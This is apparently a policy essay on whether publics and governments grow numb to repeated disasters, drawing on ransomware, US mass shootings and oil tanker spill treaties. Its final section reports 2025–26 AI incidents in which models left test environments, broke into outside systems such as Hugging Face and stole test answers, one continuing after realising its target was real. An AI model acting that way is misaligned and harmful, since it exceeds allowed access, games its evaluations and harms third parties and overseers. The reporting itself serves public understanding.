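Governments are already arguing about how to expand the convention. China has proposed new offenses that include online gambling and using AI to spread false information, while Russia's proposals include extremism and "historical content" (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). The European Union, Britain and Norway want proof of a gap in existing law before they add anything. In January 2026, governments also failed to agree on how far outside groups may take part in the convention's meetings. As with the pandemic annex, governments are paying close attention but disagree about what they want.

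### Safe havens and silent victims

There are two possible explanations besides habituation. The first is that Western legislators may be as angry as ever but have no way to arrest the people responsible. Most of the gangs that attack Britain operate from Russia, according to the Cabinet Office, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Legislators in that position would choose measures that don't need Russia's help, and they have done so with sanctions, server seizures and limits on ransom payments. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024.

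Political pressure briefly had an effect in Russia, a safe haven for ransomware gangs. In January 2022, seven months after Biden raised ransomware with Putin, Russian police arrested 14 suspected members of the gang REvil. American officials said one of them was behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and cooperation stopped. The war explains this better than any fading of public interest in ransomware.

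Safe havens don't explain everything, however. They already existed in 2021, when Washington responded vigorously, and Congress doesn't need Russia's permission to regulate hospitals.

The other rival explanation is that victims keep quiet. An attack that nobody hears about can't focus attention, and it doesn't meet the requirement in Birkland's definition that the public and officials learn of the event together. The best evidence on how many victims stay silent comes from the FBI, which secretly watched the Hive gang from inside its network for seven months. When the FBI shut the gang down in January 2023, it said only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported the attack to the police.

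If the same share held elsewhere, four out of five attacks would be missing from official records, and newspapers would never report most of the rest. Concealment therefore explains much of why thousands of attacks a year produce so little political pressure. But it can't explain why the United States passed no major law after the attack on Change Healthcare, which was front-page news.

In the American case, habituation remains a possible explanation, as do the slow release of the facts and a reporting law that Congress had already passed. The British case fits slightly better with the idea that concern builds up over repeated attacks. Ministers opened a consultation on payment bans in January 2025, before the attack on Marks & Spencer, and still went ahead nearly two years later, after several more attacks. The plan became weaker in that time, but the parts dropped were mainly duties on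 businesses, so business resistance is a likelier cause than public boredom.

Compulsory reporting in Britain or the United States would make a good natural experiment. Recorded attacks should jump when it begins, even if the actual number of attacks stays the same. If underreporting has been the main obstacle to political action, governments that publish the figures should face more pressure to act, whereas a habituated public would hear about many more attacks and react no more than it does now.

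## Mass shootings in the United States

Mass shootings are a good case for testing whether the public stops caring about recurring disasters or whether opponents of reform keep the public from acting. A mass shooting cannot be hidden the way a company can hide a ransomware attack, and American legislatures keep complete records of the bills that follow.

A mass shooting is usually defined as an attack in one place that kills at least four people besides the attacker. *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity* (Baxter-King, 2024) reports an average of 8.4 a year in the United States between 2014 and 2023, nearly five more a year than in the previous decade. Part of that rise may come from a change in counting, because *Mother Jones*, the magazine that keeps the tally, lowered its threshold to three deaths in 2013.

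### What state legislatures did

*The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, 2020) uses a dataset of more than 20,000 firearm bills and over 3,000 enacted gun laws from state legislatures between 1989 and 2014. The paper compares each state's gun legislation in the year after a mass shooting with its legislation in other years, and with that of other states at the same time.

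A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it occurred by 15 percent over the following year, and by more if the shooting got heavy news coverage. Mass shootings account for well under 1 percent of American gun deaths, but per death they had about 66 times as much effect on the number of bills as other gun homicides did.

The effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. In the year after a mass shooting, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled under Republicans, while the laws enacted under Democrats did not change significantly. Across all states, shootings did not significantly increase the number of laws tightening restrictions.

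Simple habituation does not easily explain why Republican legislators passed more gun laws than usual after mass shootings, since legislators who had grown numb to shootings would have carried on as before. Many gun owners believe that an armed bystander can stop an attacker, so they see a massacre as a reason to let more people carry guns. As with relief after hurricanes, counting only new restrictions would miss this response.

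The 15 percent is an average over 25 years, so the response could have been strong in the 1990s and weak later. Bills are also easy to introduce. And a Republican legislature doesn't always loosen gun laws. In March 2018, three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state's Republican legislature and governor raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 and allowed judges to order the removal of guns from dangerous people.

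### Have the peaks shrunk?

Public interest in a mass shooting fades quickly. Axios' *The mass shooting news cycle is still short-lived* (2019) reports that Google searches about most shootings stayed above a low threshold for only two or three weeks. The exception was the 2012 attack on Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, which held people's interest for ten nonconsecutive weeks.

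Habituation would also require later peaks to be lower than earlier ones, after adjusting for the number of victims. Journalists have often said they are. In 2018, HuffPost's *Public Outrage Over Mass Shootings Is Running On Empty* pointed out that cable news gave one attack 16 minutes of coverage on the day it happened, whereas the 1999 Columbine shooting was on the front page of the *New York Times* every day for two weeks. TheWrap's *Mass Shootings and Media* made a similar complaint about coverage of a school shooting in Minneapolis in August 2025.

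These comparisons mix up repetition with severity, as the death tolls show.

| Shooting | People killed | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Columbine, 1999 | 13 | Two weeks of front pages |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | 26 | Largest spike in searches for "guns" since records began in 2004 |
| Parkland, 2018 | 17 | Three months of unusually heavy coverage of gun control |
| El Paso, 2019 | 23 | Larger surge in searches than other recent shootings |
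| Uvalde, 2022 | 21 | Higher peak than Parkland, but a faster initial decline |
| Minneapolis, 2025 | 2 | Coverage dwindling by the same night |

The figures for Uvalde come from Axios' *Uvalde tragedy captures America's fleeting attention* (2022). The table mixes several measures, so it can't show a precise trend, but responses don't appear to have declined steadily. The smallest response was to the attack with by far the fewest deaths, and TheWrap also blames competition from a frantic week of news about the Trump administration.

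The Parkland shooting is especially hard for the habituation theory to explain. It followed two deadlier shootings, Sandy Hook and Las Vegas in 2017. Yet in the three months after Parkland, news articles mentioned terms such as "gun control" 2.5 times as often as after earlier mass shootings, according to The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence. These terms probably appeared more often because surviving students organized a national campaign, which gave reporters something new to cover.

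*Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) tests the claim that shootings have become "white noise". The researchers studied 44 public shootings between 2011 and 2021, treating those that happened close together as one event, and measured the jump in several kinds of activity immediately after each. After the ten most heavily covered events, searches for "gun control" rose by an average of 2.18 standard deviations, which is large compared with ordinary daily variation. Searches for "recycling", which the researchers included as a check, didn't rise.

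People were still responding strongly to mass shootings at the end of the decade. The largest jump in tweets with the hashtag #guncontrol followed the shootings in Atlanta and Boulder in March 2021. But less than four weeks after Boulder, a gunman killed eight people at a FedEx warehouse in Indianapolis, and the estimated effect on searches for "gun control" was negative. This might reflect habituation to rapid repetition, or a baseline inflated by searches that were still high after Boulder.

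The 20 least-covered events had almost no effect on anything Reny and colleagues measured. Habituation could therefore still operate in one way, through editors' decisions about what to cover. Coverage rises steeply with the number of victims, and if it now takes more deaths for a shooting to make the front page than it did in 2000, the public will hear less about the smaller ones. After a gunman killed five people at a bank in Louisville in 2023, a reader complained that the *Los Angeles Times* had put the story on page A-12. One newspaper's choice proves little, but a study of how many deaths it takes to reach the front page in each decade could settle whether the number has risen.

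### Steady opinions and more letters

Support for gun control mostly doesn't rise after a mass shooting, so there is little increase to fade. Baxter-King used nearly 500,000 interviews from July 2019 to January 2021, a period with ten mass shootings, and found no appreciable change in people's views on gun policy, whether they lived near a shooting or far away. The only shootings that led people across the country to give gun policy more weight were those in El Paso and Dayton, on consecutive days in August 2019, and the effect was brief.

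Earlier studies of public opinion reached conflicting conclusions. In Baxter-King's account, Newman and Hartman found that living near a mass shooting made people somewhat more supportive of gun control. Barney and Schaffner reanalyzed the same surveys and found no average effect, though some Democrats and Republicans moved further apart. Part of the problem is that "near" meant 84 miles on average in the first analysis, and the shooting could have happened decades before the interview.

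Mass shootings distress many Americans even when opinions about guns stay stable. *Silent echoes*, a 2026 study of mental health, estimates that a public mass shooting is followed by depression in an extra 1.29 million American adults and anxiety in an extra 2.27 million. Most Americans have probably made up their minds about guns long before any given shooting, so it can horrify them without changing the policies they want.

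However, more of them have acted on those opinions. In *Why Do Issues "Whose Time Has Come" Stick Around?*, Goss and Lacombe collected letters about gun laws that four large newspapers published between 1930 and 2019. The number of letters jumped after notorious shootings and then fell, as Downs would expect. To see whether it returned to its earlier level, they averaged the counts from the three years with the fewest letters in each decade.

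| Period | Letters a year in the quietest years |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 4 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 19 |
| 1990s | 60 |
| 2000s | 46 |
| 2010s | 104 |

People wrote more letters in the quietest years of the 2010s than in the busiest years of the 1980s. Supporters of regulation accounted for all of the increase in the last decade. Opponents outnumbered supporters by two or three to one until the mid-2000s, but by about 2010 the ratio had reversed.

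This is strong evidence that concern accumulated, but weaker evidence about how people responded to each shooting. Letters in quiet years slightly more than doubled between the 2000s and the 2010s, but by Baxter-King's figures, shootings rose by a similar proportion over roughly the same period, so each one may have prompted about as many letters as before. Some letter writers were also reacting to new state laws that let people carry guns without a permit. Editors choose which letters to print, though the trend appeared in all four newspapers, and surveys about contacting politicians showed a similar shift.

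### Both sides use the same massacre

If people still care, there must be another reason Congress so rarely acts. DeLeo and colleagues' explanation is that each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem, which fits what happened after Sandy Hook. Gun-control supporters blamed easy access to guns, while the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights lobby, called for armed guards in schools. Pew Research Center examined nearly 21 million Twitter posts from December 2012 to April 2013 and found that the tone of the debate shifted several times as one side or the other posted more.

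Reny and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. After the ten most heavily covered events, searches for "gun rights" rose by 1.86 standard deviations, nearly as much as searches for "gun control". Some of those searches must have come from people checking the other side's arguments. But *Information-seeking in the Wake of Tragedy*, which covers shootings since 2004, also found that a higher death toll or a school setting increased interest in both subjects. A worse massacre therefore mobilizes opponents of restrictions as well as supporters.

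Petitions for gun control gained many signatures after prominent shootings, while petitions for gun rights gained few. If the number of supporters alone decided the outcome, the gun control side should have been winning.

Majority support doesn't always get a bill through Congress. In April 2013, four months after Sandy Hook, the Senate voted on a bill to require background checks for more gun sales. *Gun Politics and Narrative Shift*, by the advocacy group The Opportunity Agenda, recounts that the NRA emailed every senator to warn that it would count the vote in its ratings. Fifty-four senators voted for the bill, but it needed 60 to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a Senate minority block most legislation.

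Public attention was near its peak, and most Americans and most senators favored the bill. Organized opposition and the 60-vote rule explain its defeat much better than numbness does. The defeat may then have caused attention to fade, although people usually assume that fading attention causes defeat. Hayes (2013), in *Will the Media Treat Navy Yard Like Newtown?*, argued that reporters lose interest in gun control unless it returns to the legislative agenda.

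Opponents of new restrictions also had little to fear from voters. In *Sticking to One's Guns*, Yousaf (2021) estimated that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. That could decide a close local race but rarely a Senate seat. Reny and colleagues cite other researchers who found no effect on elections.

Luca and colleagues found no significant increase in the gun restrictions Democratic legislatures passed after mass shootings, which fits less well with the blocking explanation. If opponents were the main obstacle, these legislatures should have passed more. One reason they didn't may be that, for much of the period studied, Democrats controlled several Southern legislatures where many of the party's own members supported gun rights. States that already had strict laws also had fewer restrictions left to pass.

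New Zealand shows how fast a legislature can move when opposition is weak. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month, by 119 votes to 1. But New Zealand had little experience of such attacks, so novelty may also have helped.

### The law of June 2022

On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later, another killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act on 25 June, the first significant federal gun law in nearly thirty years.

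The act tightened background checks for buyers under 21 and restricted gun ownership for more people who had abused a dating partner. It also funded mental health care, school safety and state programs to remove guns from dangerous people. In *Because It Can Explain the Conditions Needed to Pass Bipartisan Gun Legislation*, McDermott and Jones (2022) admit they hadn't expected the act to pass and offer four reasons why it did.

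First, public attention lasted, though Axios had called it "fleeting" on 31 May, less than four weeks before the act became law. By mid-June, 48 percent of the public called gun control a top priority for Congress, up from just after the shootings and close to the 51 percent who said the same of the economy. McDermott and Jones attribute this partly to the negotiations. The Republican senator John Cornyn and the Democrat Chris Murphy had announced talks within a week of Uvalde, and the real prospect of a law kept the subject in the news, which illustrates Hayes's argument.

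The second reason is that the bill was mild. Cornyn showed Republican colleagues private polls in which gun owners supported its provisions. The negotiators left out universal background checks, which 89 percent of the public favored, and a minimum age of 21 for buying any gun, which 79 percent favored.

The other two reasons concern the parties' interests. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to win back suburban voters before the November elections. Democrats had passed little else that year and accepted a compromise they might once have rejected as too weak. Fifteen Republican senators voted for the act. Four of them were retiring, and only two were up for re-election that year, neither of whom still had to face a Republican-only primary.

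Attention and popularity were not enough to pass a gun bill in 2013. Sandy Hook killed more people than Uvalde and drew at least as much attention, and the bill that followed it was also popular. By 2022, the balance between the organized groups had changed. According to Goss and Lacombe, the combined budgets of the national gun-control groups grew from about $12 million in 2010 to $162 million in 2019, while financial scandal weakened the NRA, which opposed both the 2013 bill and the 2022 act. Goss and Lacombe think that years of sustained public engagement were pivotal. The letters they studied end in 2019, so the link to the 2022 act is an inference, but it fits the idea of an aggregate focusing event. Under simple habituation, nine more years of shootings should have led to less action.

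### From sixty senators to every major power

A Senate minority can block a bill, much as a major power can wreck an agreement that depends on its participation. In either case, greater public alarm helps only if it reaches those who can refuse. A disaster may even harden their position if they draw the opposite lesson from it, as Republican legislatures did after shootings. Modest terms make refusal less likely but may leave out the measures that would do the most good. Negotiations that look likely to succeed, whether between senators or diplomats, can hold the attention of reporters and the public.

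Enough support is much harder to assemble for a treaty. Democrats held 50 Senate seats in 2022, so they needed any ten of the 50 Republicans and could look for those with the least to lose. Diplomats can't replace an unwilling major power with a more willing country. If an agreement needs five powers, and a disaster gives each an independent 70 percent chance of being willing to sign, the chance that all five are willing at once is only about 17 percent.

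Americans also learned of the Uvalde shooting from the same national news, and their senators answered to voters who had seen it. A disaster in one country may barely register in another. McConnell had reason to compromise before the November election because he needed suburban voters. A government that doesn't face competitive elections has no such voters to win over, so it has less reason to respond to public alarm at home.

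Governments have some advantages over senators. They can offer an unwilling country money, technology or trade concessions, and their positions may be less tied to party identity than American views on guns. Willing countries can also sign an agreement among themselves and leave it open for others to join, whereas 54 senators couldn't enact a background-check law for the states that wanted one. Such a partial agreement achieves less if the dangerous activity can move to the countries that stayed out.

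## Oil tanker spills: repeated accidents that produced treaties

Large oil tanker spills were about three times as common worldwide in the 1970s as mass shootings have recently been in the United States. Yet between 1967 and 2003, governments kept adding international rules on how tankers are built, who inspects them and who pays for spill damage. Most of these rules came through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

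The table below shows the accidents most closely tied to new rules. The spill sizes come from *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) by ITOPF, which advises shipowners and governments on spills. The figure for Erika is an upper limit, because all tanker spills in 1999 totalled 28,000 tonnes.

| Accident | Tonnes spilled | Main international result | Time from accident to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
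| Torrey Canyon, March 1967 | 119,000 | Liability convention, 1969; pollution convention (MARPOL), 1973 | 2 years 8 months; 6 years 8 months |
| Accidents near the United States, winter 1976–77 | Several spills | Protocol strengthening MARPOL, February 1978 | About 14 months |
| Amoco Cadiz, March 1978 | 223,000 | European port inspections, January 1982 | 3 years 10 months |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | 37,000 | Double hulls, 1992 | About 3 years |
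| Erika, December 1999 | At most 28,000 | Faster retirement of single-hull tankers, April 2001 | 16 months |
| Prestige, November 2002 | 63,000 | Faster retirement still, December 2003 | 13 months |

Later agreements took no longer than earlier ones and did not require larger spills, which suggests that repetition had not dulled the response. However, the later steps were easier, since bringing a deadline forward takes less negotiation than writing a treaty.

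### The Torrey Canyon and a treaty that nobody hurried to ratify

When the Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England, a 1954 treaty already limited oil pollution at sea, but no treaty covered compensation. IMO's *Liability and compensation* explains that the existing procedures suited collisions, which usually harm only the ships, their cargo and the people on board. A big spill also harms people who have nothing to do with shipping.

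IMO held an extraordinary meeting within two months. In November 1969, a conference adopted a convention that made shipowners liable for oil damage even without proof of fault, with a few exceptions. It took effect in June 1975, according to IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)*. A second treaty, in 1971, created an international compensation fund.

The larger result was MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, which governments adopted in November 1973. The Torrey Canyon accident was only partly responsible for the treaty. It had drawn attention to a larger, more routine problem. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast, then pump the oily mixture into the sea before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil Into the Ocean*,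 estimates that deliberate discharges put twice as much oil into the ocean as accidents did.

Attention then seems to have faded, much as Downs would have predicted. More than three years later, MARPOL still didn't have enough ratifications to take effect. The American government didn't send it to the Senate until March 1977, after a new run of accidents.

### American demands and the 1978 protocol

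In December 1976, the Liberian tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and more accidents followed that winter. According to an account from the time, reprinted in FreightWaves' *Oil spills changed how Americans viewed international maritime*, the news coverage made most Americans aware for the first time in a century of the difference between American and foreign-flagged ships. This suggests that a run of similar accidents sharpened public interest, at least for a few months.

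President Carter responded on 17 March 1977 with his *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress* (Carter, 1977). He ordered new rules within 60 days for every tanker above 20,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) that called at American ports, whatever its flag. New tankers would need double bottoms, and all tankers would need segregated ballast, meaning separate tanks for seawater so that it never mixes with oil. Carter also called for an international conference that year.

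The Office of Technology Assessment's *Oil Transportation by Tankers*, a 1975 report for Congress, had already analyzed double bottoms and double hulls. Congress had also tried a threat before, in a 1972 law that told the Coast Guard to impose its own tanker standards by January 1976 if other countries had not agreed to suitable ones. But according to Maritime Reporter's *The 18th Annual Tanker Conference* (1973), the head of the Coast Guard, Chester Bender, pointed out that turning tankers away would hurt Americans too, because the United States needed more and more imported oil.

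The conference met in London from 6 to 17 February 1978, eleven months after Carter's message. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules. Mitchell reports that segregated ballast added $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no financial benefit to the owner. Careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The shipping states accepted segregated ballast largely to avoid the even more expensive double hulls that the United States wanted.

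According to IMO's *History of MARPOL*, the resulting protocol also absorbed the 1973 treaty, which was still not in force, so a country that joined the protocol took on both. The combined treaty took effect in 1983, ten years after governments adopted the first version.

### Port inspections after the Amoco Cadiz

The Amoco Cadiz ran aground in Brittany on 16 March 1978, almost four weeks after the end of the conference that adopted the 1978 protocol. The accident therefore could not have prompted the protocol, although Charlebois (2012), in *History of Key Conventions*, describes the protocol as a direct response to it. The accident did change the inspection of ships in port.

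The country where a ship is registered is responsible for making sure it is safe, but some countries do this badly. Port inspections provide a second check, because officials can board a foreign ship and detain it until the owner fixes any dangerous faults. Several European maritime authorities had just drawn up an inspection agreement, the Hague Memorandum, which mainly covered crews' living and working conditions. It was about to take effect when the Amoco Cadiz ran aground, according to a history by the Paris MoU, the organization that now coordinates the inspections.

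Public anger led ministers to widen the plan to include safety and pollution. They met in December 1980, and fourteen countries signed the agreement in January 1982, which began operating that July. The process took nearly four years, which is slow for a plan that was already half drafted, but the arrangement has lasted. It now covers 27 maritime authorities, although Russia's membership is suspended, and its members adopted a 46th amendment in 2025. It is an administrative agreement rather than a treaty, but it helps enforce treaties that do bind governments.

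### Double hulls, first in America and then everywhere

The Exxon Valdez spilled a sixth as much oil as the Amoco Cadiz and ranks only 36th on ITOPF's list. Yet the spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, according to Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997). The culprit was easy to identify. According to Mowl's summary of Birkland's work with Nath, Exxon first blamed floating ice and then the captain, while environmental groups blamed Exxon for letting an incompetent captain command the ship.

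The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers to have double hulls, with a second wall inside the first, so that a moderate impact can tear the outer wall without releasing oil. It also barred most large single-hull tankers, including foreign ones, from American waters starting in 2010. In November 1990, the United States asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO) to make double hulls an international requirement, according to the National Academies. IMO members adopted the requirement in 1992 for new tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more, but allowed alternative designs that the IMO approved.

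The rules gave owners of existing ships plenty of time. From 1995, owners had to convert or retire single-hull tankers when they reached a certain age, up to 30 years. IMO's *Tanker safety* explains that shipyards could not have replaced the whole fleet at once without severely disrupting trade. The long transition also made the change affordable, since many owners would soon have needed new ships anyway.

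The Exxon Valdez accident also prompted a convention on preparing for spills, which governments adopted in November 1990. But the alarm that led Congress to pass a strong national law that year also kept the United States out of the 1984 protocols on compensation, because Congress preferred its own liability rules. When President George H. W. Bush signed the act, he publicly regretted that it left out ratification of the protocols, according to *Exxon Valdez changes the world*, by the tanker owners' association Intertanko.

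### The Erika, the Prestige and Europe's threats

The Erika broke up off France in December 1999. Investigators blamed age, corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys. Double hulls were already compulsory for new tankers, so regulators had to decide how long existing single-hull tankers could keep sailing.

In late 2000, European transport ministers threatened to ban single-hull tankers from their waters unless governments agreed to act worldwide, according to Marine Link's *EU Passes Ban On Single Hull Tankers* (2001). IMO had opposed a regional ban. edie's *European Commission sets the stage for tighter control of oil tankers* quotes an IMO spokesperson, who predicted that the unwanted ships would "go to Africa or Asia" and pointed out that Europeans had objected when the United States made its own rules a decade earlier. But IMO brought a committee meeting forward to April 2001,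 and its members agreed to retire most single-hull tankers by 2015. The EU then dropped its plan for separate rules, as Marine Link's *EU Erika I Proposals Close to Adoption* (2001) reports. Governments had also raised compensation limits by half in October 2000, ten months after the accident.

The Prestige sank off Galicia, in north-western Spain, in November 2002. Two of the 20 largest spills on ITOPF's list had already happened at La Coruña, on the same coast, in 1976 and 1992. Spain responded to this third spill by passing its own ban on single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil into its ports, a stronger reaction than we would expect if repeated spills numbed the people who live with them.

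This time the EU acted before negotiating. From October 2003, its regulation banned larger single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports and shortened the phase-out deadlines for those carrying other cargoes. According to Marine Link (2003), IMO's secretary-general, William O'Neil, protested that members had already agreed to fast-track Europe's proposals. At a special meeting in December, an IMO committee moved the main worldwide deadline from 2015 to 2010, with some exemptions. In May 2003, governments had also created a third layer of compensation for victims in countries that chose to join.

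### When silence counts as consent

These changes could take effect quickly because IMO's committees meet regularly and can amend existing treaties without a new diplomatic conference. The way countries approve amendments is an even more important reason for this speed.

Under the older shipping treaties, an amendment usually took effect only after two thirds of the member countries had accepted it. Governments approved amendments in London but then did not formally accept them at home. According to IMO's *Conventions*, the 1960 convention on safety at sea was amended several times between 1966 and 1973, but none of those amendments received enough acceptances to take effect.

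IMO responded by adopting "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment now takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object beforehand. For most technical parts of the 1974 safety convention, the threshold is more than a third of the members, or members that own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. MARPOL also uses tacit acceptance. Amendments generally take effect in 18 to 24 months, but the ones that followed the Erika and the Prestige took about 16.

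Suppose a treaty has 150 members, of which 60 accept an amendment, 10 object and 80 never reply. Under the old rule, the amendment fails because it needs 100 acceptances. Under the new rule, tacit acceptance, it passes because 51 countries would have to object to stop it, unless the 10 objectors own half the world's ships. Because silence now counts as consent, the reform goes ahead even if public attention fades after the vote, whereas a treaty like the Pandemic Agreement still needs governments to act after that point.

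A country can also exempt itself. In February 2002, the United States declared that the post-Erika amendments would not bind it without its specific approval, as it had done with the double-hull amendments of 1992, according to Marine Link (2002). It kept its 1990 act instead. This option probably makes agreement easier, because a government with an objection can stay out without blocking everyone else, but it is less useful when the country staying out is the main source of the danger.

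Tacit acceptance doesn't help with new treaties either. IMO's members adopted a convention on compensation for spills of chemicals and other hazardous cargoes in 1996. According to Charlebois, it still wasn't in force sixteen years later. Most of the quick results after tanker accidents depended on a treaty that had taken a decade to come into effect.

### How much credit belongs to American and European pressure

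According to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, the United States and Europe largely prompted the switch to double hulls. On that view, other countries gave in to pressure from two rich markets rather than being persuaded by the accidents.

The record supports much of this. Shipping states accepted segregated ballast in 1978 to avoid something worse. The international double-hull rule followed an American law that already required double hulls, and the two later deadlines followed European threats. An owner who wants to deliver oil to New York has to buy a double-hull tanker whatever IMO decides. That owner competes on other routes with cheaper single-hull ships, and so has a reason to want the same rule for everyone. Intertanko supported a worldwide timetable that brought Europe's proposal into line with the American act, according to Marine Link's *Accelerated phase-out of single hull tankers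 and CAS* (2001).

But the United States had a valuable market before 1977 and throughout the 1980s, and Europe had one before the Erika spill. Both could have closed their ports at any time, and they used that power most forcefully in the months after an accident. The clearest example is the double hull, which American officials couldn't get other countries to accept in 1978. They succeeded in 1992, after the Exxon Valdez spill had led Congress to pass a law. Powerful governments needed accidents to make them willing to act, and they needed valuable markets to bring other countries along.

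### Spills off poorer coasts

All the accidents in the table happened off western Europe or the United States. Charlebois's history attributes no treaty to the largest tanker spill on record, the 287,000 tonnes of oil that the Atlantic Empress lost off Tobago in 1979. It also does not mention the Castillo de Bellver's spill of 252,000 tonnes off South Africa in 1983.

Distance from land explains some of this. ITOPF notes that several of the biggest spills needed little or no response because the oil never reached a coast. The Odyssey, for example, spilled 132,000 tonnes 700 nautical miles from Canada in 1988. Being near a rich country wasn't enough to produce a new rule either. Seven more of the 20 largest spills happened on or near European coasts, including 144,000 tonnes at Genoa in 1991 and 85,000 in Shetland in 1993, and Charlebois doesn't credit any of them with a new rule.

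Still, no accident off a poor country seems to have led to a new international rule, as the Erika did. The Katina P spilled 67,000 tonnes off Mozambique in 1992, slightly more than the Prestige, but shipowners did not need Mozambique's ports. The objection that only rich coasts counted is therefore mostly right. A spill off a rich coast was close to necessary for a new rule, though far from sufficient.

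Offshore drilling shows why ports matter. After the Montara platform spilled oil in the Timor Sea in 2009, Indonesia proposed a treaty on liability for such accidents. Discussion was still very preliminary in 2012. Indonesia had less influence than France, but that can't fully explain the lack of a treaty, because the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster off the United States hadn't produced one by then either. Countries can set conditions for tankers that enter their ports, but they have no such control over a drilling rig that stays in another country's waters.

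### Did success keep spills shocking?

Tanker spills fit most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but they were not rare in the 1970s. ITOPF counts a spill as large if it exceeds 700 tonnes.

| Period | Large spills | Average per year | Total oil spilled (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 245 | 24.5 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 94 | 9.4 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 77 | 7.7 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 32 | 3.2 | 196,000 |
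| 2010s | 18 | 1.8 | 164,000 |
| 2020–25 | 14 | 2.3 | 42,000 |

(The totals for oil also include spills of 7 to 700 tonnes.) A large spill happened about every 15 days in the 1970s and about every seven months in the 2010s. The steady flow of rules may have continued because each reform made spills rarer, so the next one was more surprising and drew a strong response, which led to another reform. People learning from experience would react this way, and it would explain why a spill as small as the Erika's could change rules worldwide.

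The early history doesn't fit, however. Governments agreed on MARPOL and its protocol in the decade when large spills were most common. An accident could evidently still draw attention if it was big enough or close enough to politically important beaches, even when large spills were happening every two weeks. Smaller spills were also enough to prompt action later for a simpler reason. By 1999, Europeans could point to an American law and ask for the same protection, so they had only the timetable left to negotiate.

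Treaties did not cause the whole decline either. Large spills fell from 32 in 1979 to 4 in 1982, before MARPOL was in force. Owners may have begun complying early, because the protocol's equipment standards applied to ships built from 1980. But a recession also reduced the oil trade in those years, and the number of large spills rose to 13 in 1983. The later decline is better evidence that the rules worked, because it continued while the oil trade grew. Spills caused by hull failure dropped sharply after the 1990s, as expected if newer ships and stricter inspections were preventing them.

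The decline in large spills has stopped. There were six in 2024, the most in any year since 1997, although all the tanker spills that year together released less than a sixth as much oil as the Prestige. The only spill since 2002 to exceed the Prestige's was the Sanchi's, off Shanghai in 2018, and it involved a lighter oil that does less lasting damage. So nobody yet knows whether two quiet decades would make another spill like the Prestige's more shocking or leave the public and governments out of practice at responding.

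## AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI incidents in this section became public within three months, between July and October 2026, whereas governments have had more than half a century to react to tanker spills. The term "AI incident" can also refer to crashes of self-driving cars or scams with cloned voices, but the incidents that worried governments in 2026 mostly involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. None of these agents is known to have physically hurt anyone, so the incidents are a reasonable test of how people respond to moderate incidents in quick succession.

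### From a spying campaign to twenty visa applications

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to try to spy on about thirty companies and government agencies. People planned the campaign and chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for anyone to check its account.

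The next large incident was an attack by an autonomous AI system rather than a human. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced the break-in on 16 July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system reached some internal datasets and several credentials, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

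Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, when they left the test's closed environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls this the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out.

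Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. One model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while another reached the same conclusion and continued.

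More cases came to light in August. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, from January, in records that its first search had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model had also hacked a real company during a safety test.

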